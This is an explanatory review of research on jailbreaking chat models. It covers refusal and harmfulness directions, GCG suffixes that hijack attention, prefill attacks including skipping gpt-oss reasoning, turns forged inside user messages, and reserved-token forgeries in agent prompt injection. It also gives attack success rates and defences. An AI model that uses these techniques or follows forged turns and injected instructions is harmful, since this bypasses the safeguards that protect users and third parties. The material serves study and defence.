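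This pattern could be a by-product of something else, so Zhao and colleagues tested how the two representations affect the model's behavior. They extracted a "harmfulness direction" at the end of the instruction and a "refusal direction" at the end of the template, each as the difference between two average vectors. Adding either direction to the vectors of a harmless request could make Llama 3 refuse it, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

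Since both directions can produce refusals, this test doesn't separate them. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The correct answer for a harmful request therefore sounded like agreement instead of refusal. When they added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally stayed at "No". When they subtracted the harmfulness direction from harmful requests, the models began to answer that these could not cause harm, but subtracting the refusal direction did not have that effect.

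This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, but weaker evidence for a clean division between the two positions, because the clusters are averages over groups without clear boundaries. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the cut-off they used to assign requests may not be the right one.

Fine-tuning can damage a model's representation of refusal and leave its representation of harmfulness largely intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began accepting new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. However, the compliant answers came from the model itself with its refusal direction reversed, so the training may have taught it to change only that direction.

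*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports a similar result without that complication, in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had lost refusals through fine-tuning. A probe for whether a request was harmful kept an accuracy of 0.98 in both models. A probe for whether the model would refuse did no better in any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. The second result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe's labels came from the model's own behaviour, and if a model complies with nearly everything, the probe has very few refusals to learn from.

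### Suffixes that crowd out the request

If the decision to refuse forms in the template tokens, an attacker can interfere with it without changing those tokens, by controlling the information they receive from earlier tokens. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that a well-known family of jailbreaks does this. These attacks use an automated search to find a short, meaningless string, then add it to the end of a harmful request. Because the string sits inside the user's message, an ordinary customer of a hosted service can use the attack.

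Ben-Tov and colleagues used a search method called GCG to generate 1,200 jailbreak suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They had optimised each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of the others, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

Researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later part of the sequence at a time. The attack consistently failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens after the instruction, but blocking other paths mattered only occasionally. They also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request, and copied what attention had added at the template tokens in the successful attack into the failed one. This change at a few positions made most of the failed attacks succeed, even though their prompts still contained the original suffixes.

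They then measured how much each part of the prompt contributes there. Let $Y_i$ be the vector that attention brings from token $i$ to the last template position, and $Y$ the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\left\langle \sum_{i\in T} Y_i,\;Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how much the group's contribution points in the same direction as the total. The scores across the whole prompt add up to 1.

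The GCG suffixes were about 1.5 times as dominant as other text in the same place, including random characters, formatting instructions and jailbreaks written by people. In some layers, almost everything that attention brought to the last position came from the suffix rather than the harmful request.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more. In the layer where this relationship was strongest, the rank correlation over 350 suffixes was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. The relationship persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so it isn't simply a side effect of success. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and they measured only the size of a suffix's contribution, not what it contains.

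Not all jailbreaks work this way. Zhao and colleagues found that GCG suffixes and hand-made jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal, while some of the requests still registered as harmful. Requests reworded to be persuasive sometimes registered as harmless. No change to the template tokens would help in those cases, because the model has already classified the request as harmless by the time it reaches the template.

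### Why a few fixed positions are easy to disrupt

Part of the weakness comes from the arithmetic of attention. A head computes a score $s_i$ for each token and turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Because attention weights sum to 1, a token with a high score takes weight from all the others. If the softmax terms for the request add up to 1, and those for the rest of the prompt also add up to 1, the request gets half of the weight. If an attacker then adds a suffix whose terms add up to 8, the request's share falls to a tenth, even though its wording is unchanged. A later step might make up for the loss in a longer or more varied chain of decisions, but there are few later steps when the decision depends on a handful of positions just before the reply.

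The post-instruction tokens are also the same in every conversation, so an attacker's string that dominates them for one request has a fair chance of dominating them for another. This probably explains why suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised for one request worked on others.

Some concentration is unavoidable in any format, because a transformer predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at the last position, and everything that affects that word has to pass through there. Leong and colleagues allowed for this by leaving the last position out of their replacements, and the other template tokens still mattered far more than the instruction. Training seems to be why models draw so little on the instruction itself at that point.

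The mechanism also helps explain the difference Jiang and colleagues found between omitting the template and using another model's. With no markers, the model has to predict the first word of the reply directly from the user's last word, a position where it represents harm but hasn't yet formed a clear refusal. ChatML's subwords give it several more positions in which to form one. This explanation is an inference, since none of these studies examined a model's internals while it read another model's template. It is also incomplete, because ChatML gave Vicuna the same extra positions and Vicuna still complied.

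All of this evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023 and 2024. Researchers outside the large companies can't run the same experiments on the leading commercial models because their weights are not public.

### Remedies and their limits

Leong and colleagues propose detaching the safety decision from the template. Probes they trained to recognise harm at template positions also recognised it in the reply as the model wrote it. Their method runs these probes during generation and, when they detect harmful content, adjusts the model's internal vectors to restore the refusal. This gives the model further chances to stop after it starts a harmful reply. In one comparison, the method reduced an attack's success rate from 56.6% to 16.2%.

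*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the model's dependence on the template instead of trying to reduce it. It inserts the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of a reply and reads the model's internal vectors there. Probes at these tokens told harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy on validation data, clearly better than probes on the last word of the reply. The two kinds of conversation were hard to separate immediately after the prompt and became easier to separate as the reply grew longer. A defender can therefore use the model's association between assistant markers and safety by adding more of these markers.

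Another option is to filter requests using the model's recognition of harm instead of its refusal decision. Zhao and colleagues built a filter, Latent Guard, that computes a request's harmfulness score at the end of the instruction and flags the request if the score is positive. It needs no second model and only 200 examples to set up. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. The table gives the percentage of requests each filter classified correctly, among those that had fooled the model in question.

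| Model | Filter | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Hand-made jailbreak prompts | Plain harmful requests the model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
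| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 59.4 |

Latent Guard was better in most of these tests, but it missed nearly half of the hand-made jailbreak prompts on Qwen2 and at least 40% of the plain harmful requests on both Llama 3 and Qwen2. The missed plain requests do not fit the theory well, because the filter should have caught them if the models had recognised the harm and merely failed to refuse.

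Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to stop suffixes from dominating. As the model reads a prompt, their method takes the connections from the user's text to the template tokens and cuts the 1% with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their strength. On 1,500 prompts with GCG suffixes, this reduced the attack success rate from about 60% on each model to 9.3% for Gemma 2, 16.3% for Qwen2.5 and 23.7% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the attacker had made the suffixes before the defence existed. An attacker who knew about it could search for suffixes that spread their influence over more connections, and the reported success rates don't cover that case.

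Simpler defences did poorly when Jiang and colleagues tried them on Vicuna with its markers removed. Reminding the model to be responsible, both before and after the request, reduced the attack success rate from 40.4% to 16.3%. SafeDecoding, which adjusts next-token probabilities using a safety-tuned copy of the model, raised the rate from 40.4% to 55.0%. Measured by the phrase check, however, SafeDecoding lowered the rate from 90.6% to 75.4%, so it increased both refusal phrases and harmful replies. Both defences also made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Adversarial training, in which developers fine-tune a model to refuse examples of the attacks, worked much better but also made the model somewhat less useful.

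A defence that runs alongside the model works only while it is switched on. The operator of a hosted service can use Latent Guard or weaken the connections from a suffix, and customers can't turn these defences off. But an attacker who can delete the template is usually running the model on their own machine, so they can also delete the reminder or the probe. Only a change to the weights has any chance of lasting against that attacker.

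Refusals restored by further training can also depend on the format. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a "template-consistency trap": if developers retrain a model that has lost its refusals on examples in one template, it may still comply in another. The paper's alternative is to train the model to match the word probabilities of two teachers, the original safe model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on ordinary tasks. The idea is that the original model's tendency to refuse shows in its probabilities largely regardless of the template, so a model that learns to match them should depend less on any particular format. This method was much less sensitive to template changes than training on formatted refusals, but not immune to them.

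## What happens when an attacker writes the start of the model's reply

An attacker who can write in the assistant's turn can start the reply with a prefill, without removing or altering any markers.

### Refusal as a product of probabilities

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so one tiny factor is enough to make it tiny. Safety training can therefore make a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ very unlikely just by making its opening unlikely, even if all the later factors stay as they were. A prefill of the first $k$ tokens, $h_{\le k}$, takes the first $k$ factors out of the product:

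$$p(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})=\frac{p(h\mid x)}{p(h_{\le k}\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself, so the attacker gains more by writing an opening that the model was less likely to produce.

Here is an example with invented numbers, which treats a harmful reply as three stages instead of hundreds of tokens.

| Stage | Probability, given the stages before it (invented) |
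|---|---|
| the model opens by agreeing | 0.01 |
| it begins to answer instead of turning back | 0.60 |
| it gives the full answer | 0.90 |

The product is 0.0054, so the model gives the full harmful answer about once in 185 attempts. If the attacker writes the agreement, the chance rises to 0.60 × 0.90, or 54%. If the attacker also writes the beginning of the answer, it rises to 90%. The request and the model's weights are the same in all three cases.

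A prefill works only if the model is likely to keep complying after the words the attacker wrote. If the model had learned to refuse 99% of the time even after a reply that began by agreeing, writing the agreement for it would achieve very little.

### Safety training that mostly changes the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that the later probabilities are high because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment.

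On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with a refusal, either "I cannot" or "I apologize", 96.1% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The next experiment used these openings on the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which have had no safety training. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions when it wrote the whole reply itself, but only 2.1% when the reply had to start with an apology and "but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, someone who begins to refuse usually goes on refusing, and the base models had already learned this in pretraining. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than the opening words of a refusal.

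To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same instructions from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. They fed each answer to a chat model and its base model and compared their predictions at every position, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}$$

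The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D_k$ is zero if the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model's predictions for the next token are much closer to those it would have made before safety training.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. First, people who write example replies for training don't write ones that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, developers score replies that the model writes itself. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, training has almost no chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

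They then prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first part of each harmful answer. With 5 tokens, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. The rate was 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The levelling off suggests that "a few tokens deep" is slightly too strong. Even with 40 tokens prefilled, the model avoided giving a harmful reply in 43% of cases, so some of its safety training must affect more than the opening tokens.

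The same concentration in the first few tokens makes refusals easy to remove by fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and six training steps raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. They then designed a loss that strongly discourages changes to the predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly discourages changes to later ones. With this loss, training on the 100 examples produced harmful replies to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. The new loss also reduced the success rate of a deliberately planted backdoor from 90.9% to 10.9%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could require this loss, but nobody can impose it on a person who has downloaded the weights.

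### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues' remedy for prefills is to train the model on the situation it never meets in ordinary safety training. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half of the time, the model practised giving the refusal straight away. The other half, they placed the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, with $k$ chosen at random between 1 and 100. The resulting text is incoherent, since the reply begins a list of instructions and switches to a refusal in mid-sentence. To protect the model's ordinary behaviour, they mixed in harmless instructions $x'$ with the model's own original answers $y'$. The loss was

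$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

The first term rewards the model for refusing after a harmful start, but not for producing that start, because the loss covers only the tokens of $r$. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
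|---|---|---|
| prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffixes, on AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training reduced the model's general helpfulness only slightly, as measured by AlpacaEval. A judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after.

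GCG suffixes became less effective even though the training contained none. GCG usually searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, which puts the model in much the same position as a prefill does. The drop in effectiveness therefore supports the idea that the two attacks exploit the same weakness.

The prefill results are less conclusive than they look. Every test prefill was the first 5 to 40 tokens of a plain harmful answer, and the model had been trained on the same kind of text at the same lengths. A prefill in another form might still work, and Qi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the training and tried to get round it.

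### Prefills against eight chat models

Jiang and colleagues tested their message overflow attack with three kinds of opening on four open-weight and four commercial models. The first was the same few words of agreement for every request. The second was a sentence agreeing to the particular request. The third was a set of five agreeing openings per request, written by a model without safety training, so part of any advantage it has may come from the extra attempts. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that received a harmful reply, as judged by Llama-Guard-2.

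| Model | No prefill | Fixed opening | Tailored opening | Generated openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 95.2 |
| Mistral | 22.9 | 83.8 | 53.9 | 90.4 |
| Llama 2 | 0.0 | 36.4 | 20.8 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0 | 24.2 | 11.0 | 48.1 |

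Adding a few words at the start of the assistant's turn usually led to more harmful replies than removing the whole template. Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 50.0% of requests without its markers, but to 84.2% with the markers intact and the fixed opening in the assistant's turn. Of the five models tested both ways, only GPT-3.5 gave harmful replies more often without its markers than with any of the prefills.

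Testing a model with only one opening would give a poor idea of how vulnerable it is. Claude 2.1 resisted the fixed opening fairly well but failed badly against the tailored one, while the fixed opening worked better than the tailored one against Claude 3 Opus.

Prefills also make other attacks more effective. On Llama 2, GCG suffixes succeeded for 32.9% of requests alone and 68.3% when combined with the fixed opening.

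Adversarial training against prefills can be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna this way on 60% of the AdvBench requests and tested it on the rest. After 20 passes through the data, the fixed opening succeeded 1.9% of the time and the tailored one 6.4%. But in three further runs that mixed in ordinary instructions and used other training settings, the fixed opening succeeded 17.3%, 50.6% and 68.0% of the time. Reminding the model to be responsible barely helped against tailored openings, which still succeeded 86.2% of the time.

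### Faking a prefill from inside the user's message

A customer who can't write in the assistant's turn may try to forge one. They type the request, then the markers that would end their turn and open the assistant's, then the start of a reply. In the notation Jiang and colleagues use for the template, with asterisks for the markers that the attacker types, the model receives

$$b\oplus r_1\oplus\underbrace{m\oplus e^{*}\oplus b^{*}\oplus r_2^{*}\oplus s}_{\text{the user's message}}\oplus e\oplus b\oplus r_2$$

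If the forgery works, the middle of this sequence looks like a request followed by a reply that has already begun. A true prefill ends with $s$, so the next token has to continue it. With a forgery, the server adds its own closing tokens after $s$, and the model starts a new reply at the positions where it normally computes whether to refuse. The forgery may also fail because the server encodes the typed markers as subwords or because the attacker guessed the wrong markers.

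Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Context*, tested such forgeries on five models. They added a forged assistant marker and an agreeing sentence to four existing jailbreak methods and sent 104 requests from AdvBench. Among other things, they measured how often the reply began with the planted opening. With a true prefill, every reply would begin this way, so the measure indicates how well the forgery imitates one.

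| Model | Replies that began with the planted opening (%), across four jailbreak methods |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 71–100 |
| Mixtral | 58–86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 19–90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32–42 |
| GPT-4 | 0–46 |

For the OpenAI models, Zhou and colleagues used a marker that OpenAI had declared for GPT-2, and they couldn't confirm that the newer models recognised it. They also suspect that the long texts some jailbreak methods produce distracted the models from the marker.

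The GPT-4 results don't fit the explanation that the model treats the planted text as its own words. When Zhou and colleagues added the planted text to a jailbreak method called AutoDAN, none of GPT-4's replies began with the planted opening. Yet the attack success rate rose from 19.3% to 84.2%, and the average harmfulness score rose from 2.14 to 4.16 out of 5. The planted text made GPT-4 more compliant, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the marker from that of the agreeing sentence after it.

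Their success rates include any reply without a refusal phrase, so a reply can count as a success without being harmful. On Vicuna, adding the forgery to AutoDAN raised the success rate from 47.1% to 52.3%, but the harmfulness score fell from 4.16 to 2.11.

### Prefills against recent open-weight models

The largest study of true prefills is a more recent paper, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026). It tested 50 open-weight models from six providers, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to at least several hundred billion. Thirteen were base models, and the rest had been trained for chat or reasoning.

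Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, many about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 115 prefills, with five versions of each of 23 kinds. An openly available model with its refusals removed wrote most of these, so an attacker wouldn't have to write them by hand.

Two separate models judged every reply. A reply counted as a success, $S=1$, only if both judges considered it harmful and the one that gave graded scores rated its help at 4 or more out of 5. If $R$ is the set of requests, $a$ a kind of prefill and $v$ a version of it, the two main measures are

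$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\max_a\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_v S(r,a,v)\qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\max_{a,v}S(r,a,v)$$

The first describes an attacker who tries all five versions of the most effective kind of prefill, and the second describes one who tries all 115 prefills on every request.

To account for repeated attempts, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no prefill and split these attempts into 23 groups of five to match the first measure. The table gives the percentage of ClearHarm requests that succeeded on six of the most recent models.

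| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best kind of prefill | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prefilled in its reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17.3 | 25.1 |
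| gpt-oss-120b, with empty reasoning | 14.5 | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100.0 |

For most of these models, the prefills themselves account for nearly all of the effect. DeepSeek-R1 and many Llama models are exceptions, because they answered most of the requests without prefills if asked often enough. Llama-3-8B gave no harmful replies to plain AdvBench requests in Jiang and colleagues' test. But when each ClearHarm request was tried 115 times without a prefill, it gave at least one harmful reply to 89.4% of them. Prefills raised this to 97.2%.

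StrongREJECT is a second set of 313 requests that covers a wider range of harm. When the attacker could try every prefill, the six models gave harmful replies to between 80% and 97% of these requests. As before, gpt-oss-120b was tested with empty reasoning.

#### Where the prefill goes

Most of these models reason before they answer, and their templates separate the reasoning from the final reply. Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. In a typical attack that they counted as successful, the model wrote out the harmful information in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. Counting this as a success is right for someone who runs the model on their own machine and can read everything it writes. On a hosted service that hid the reasoning, the customer would see only the refusal.

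OpenAI's gpt-oss models were much harder to attack this way. They usually explained in their reasoning why the request was not allowed, then refused. The attack that worked used the template to open and close an empty reasoning channel, then placed the prefill in the final answer. With all 115 prefills available, this raised the success rate on gpt-oss-120b from 25.1% to 100%. Without a prefill, the empty channel raised the share of requests that got a harmful reply over 115 attempts from 0.6% to 29.6%. Much of this model's refusal behavior seems to depend on its reasoning, which a few format tokens can skip.

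Newer Qwen reasoning models largely ignored an early end-of-reasoning marker and reasoned anyway, so the trick doesn't carry over to every model.

A prefill written for a particular model can also succeed where general ones fail. One prefill imitated gpt-oss-120b's safety check, including a verdict that the request was safe. It worked on 92.2% of requests without skipping the model's reasoning.

#### Which openings work

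A short general promise to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over the six models, even though it was the type closest to the fixed opening that worked so well in 2024. Openings that agreed to the specific request succeeded on 47.1%. Jiang and colleagues' study used different requests and judges, but the gap between the studies is wide enough to suggest that developers have made some progress against the simplest prefills.

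The most effective prefills, at 73.7%, imitated a system message telling the model to help. Made-up scholarly citations on the topic came next at 67.5%, followed by headings for a set of instructions at 67.3%. Prefills that scrambled the text, for example by reversing words, did poorly. The safety training in these models apparently covers plain agreement better than other ways a harmful reply can begin, a gap that Qi and colleagues' tests left open.

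#### Differences between models

Larger models were no safer in most families. In one family of Qwen reasoning models they were less safe: attacks succeeded 69.8% of the time at 4 billion parameters, 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues wonder whether the larger models' mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token, affects robustness. Results for the non-reasoning versions make this doubtful, because the 30 and 235 billion parameter models use the same design and attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time on both.

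The scoring may make Qwen3-Next Thinking look more robust than it is. In the table, the most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 32.4% of requests, which makes the model appear the most robust after gpt-oss. But an attack counted as a success only if both judges rated the same reply harmful. The success rate was 87.7% according to one judge and 97.2% according to the other. Requiring both judges to agree made almost no difference for Qwen3-Next Instruct. They may have disagreed more about the Thinking model because many of its replies mixed harmful reasoning with a final refusal.

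#### Effect on the quality of answers

A jailbreak that makes the model much less capable is less dangerous, so Struppek and colleagues also tried prefills on harmless problems from MATH-500, a set of maths questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2% on the maths test. With its reasoning left empty, it lost between 10 and 54 percentage points there with nearly every kind of prefill, and 14.8 points on average on the science test. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept their reasoning, lost little or nothing on most prefills. The prefill that imitated gpt-oss-120b's safety check lowered its score by only 4.8 points in maths and 4.1 in science. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from skipping the reasoning. An attacker who wants facts instead of a calculation may not care about this loss.

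Another model, GPT-5.2, compared prefilled models' answers to harmful requests with those from copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and judged which were clearer and more complete. It chose the prefilled answers 86.9% of the time for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited copies' answers 85.8% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. So for some models, a person with the weights gets better results by editing them than by prefilling.

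The success rates show that the models stopped refusing, but not how much the answers would help somebody build a weapon. No expert checked whether the harmful answers were correct, and the requests mostly called for general information.

### Which services accept a prefill

Anthropic's documentation page *Prefill Claude's response* recommends prefills to developers for skipping introductory remarks, keeping Claude in character during role-play and getting output in a fixed format such as JSON. According to the page, prefills don't work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering, and they can't end in a space. Anthropic gives no safety reason for the rule against a final space, but the rule happens to exclude the trailing space that made Vicuna answer harmful requests.

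In March 2026, Anthropic still documented prefilling, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the example, but newer Claude models reject it. *Bug*, a user's report on Google's developer forum, describes the error for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on Google's Vertex AI service. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, by cormierjohn, reports the same error for Claude Opus 4.7 on the data platform Databricks and quotes the requirement that the conversation "end with a user message". Since both platforms return this error, the restriction probably comes from the models rather than the platforms.

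Earlier, whether an attacker could prefill a model's reply sometimes depended on which company hosted the model. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues could not prefill GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's own interface, but Microsoft's Azure service let them write the entire prompt, including the chat-format markers. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several providers, which they did not name, still supported prefilling.

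When the provider of a hosted model rejects prefills, customers who want to jailbreak the model lose the most direct method and can only forge turns inside their own messages. Rejecting prefills can also break harmless software. The user on Google's forum was running a coding tool whose sessions failed partway through, apparently because the tool had sent a conversation history that ended with one of Claude's own messages.

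## How much power comes from the reserved token itself

A forged chat marker could fool a model through its text, which looks like a turn boundary, or through its reserved id, if the tokenizer produces one. Most experiments with forged turns change both at once. For example, *ChatInject* (2025) wraps hidden instructions in an agent's own chat template. When an experiment in its appendix replaced the template's characters with Unicode lookalikes, the attack success rate on Qwen3 fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, but the replacement changed the text as well as the ids.

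A model's operator controls only the token ids, so if most of a forged turn's effect comes from them, a better tokenizer setting would stop most forged turns. In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues published an experiment that keeps the text fixed and changes only the ids.

### Same text, different ids

They sampled 400 "direct harm" cases and 400 "data stealing" cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. The hostile instruction tells the agent to call a harmful tool in the direct harm cases and to send out the user's data in the data stealing cases.

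The researchers used one fixed forgery for each model family. It closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, and then reopened a user turn. They fed token ids straight to the models, so they could choose how to encode each marker, and they compared four conditions.

| Condition | Forged markers | Rest of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | reserved ids | normal encoding |
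| Split | subwords | normal encoding |
| Matched | reserved ids | some ordinary words broken into extra tokens |
| Plaintext | plain labels such as "System:" | normal encoding |

The prompts in the first three conditions decode to identical text.

Comparing Reserved with Split is not enough to isolate the effect of the reserved token, because splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, depending on the model. Models can also behave differently when the same text is tokenized differently. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split text into tokens at random and found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their normal performance over 20 benchmarks. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that the loss in performance varies with the language.

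The Matched condition controls for this. It adds exactly as many tokens as Split does, but takes them from ordinary words at the start of the tool result and leaves the reserved ids alone. The two prompts then have the same text and the same length, and the markers' ids are the difference of interest. Zhan and colleagues call the difference in attack success rate (ASR) the identity gap:

$$\Delta=\text{ASR}(\text{Matched})-\text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

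Any flaw in this control probably makes the gap too small. Split uses the tokenizer's standard encoding of the marker's characters, but Matched breaks words into fragments that the tokenizer would never produce. Any confusion this causes lowers the success rate in Matched.

They computed the gap case by case. If $b$ of the $n$ cases succeed only in Matched and $c$ succeed only in Split, the gap is $(b-c)/n$. With 400 cases, a gap of 8 percentage points means that the reserved ids gave the attacker a net 32 more successes. Some results changed between identical runs, even though the models always picked the most probable token, because the serving software groups requests differently each time, which affects rounding. The researchers therefore ran everything three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

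### The gap in four model families

The table gives attack success rates in per cent and the identity gap in percentage points. GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B are open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and ByteDance, respectively.

| Model and attack | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
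| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

For Llama on direct harm, 97.8 minus 39.7 is 58.1, but the published gap is 58.2 because of rounding. The gap ranges from 39 to 66 points across Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. Encoding the forged markers as subwords would stop more than half of the successful attacks in five of these six rows and just under half in the sixth.

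Reserved and Matched never differ by more than 1.7 points, so the extra tokens by themselves barely reduce the attack's success. Their position could still matter, because Split disturbs the text at the marker and Matched does so about two dozen tokens earlier. To test this, the researchers put the extra tokens right beside the marker. This changed little except on Llama, where breaking up the words just after a marker lowered the direct-harm gap from 58.2 to 44.1 points. Up to a quarter of Llama's gap may therefore come from disruption near the marker.

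#### Why Qwen3-8B is different

On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's effect comes from the marker's text. Markers encoded as subwords had success rates 55 points higher than plain labels on direct harm and 48 points higher on data stealing. The exact spelling also matters. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, keeping its length and number of tokens the same, the success rate fell by 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 points in either direction on every other model they tested.

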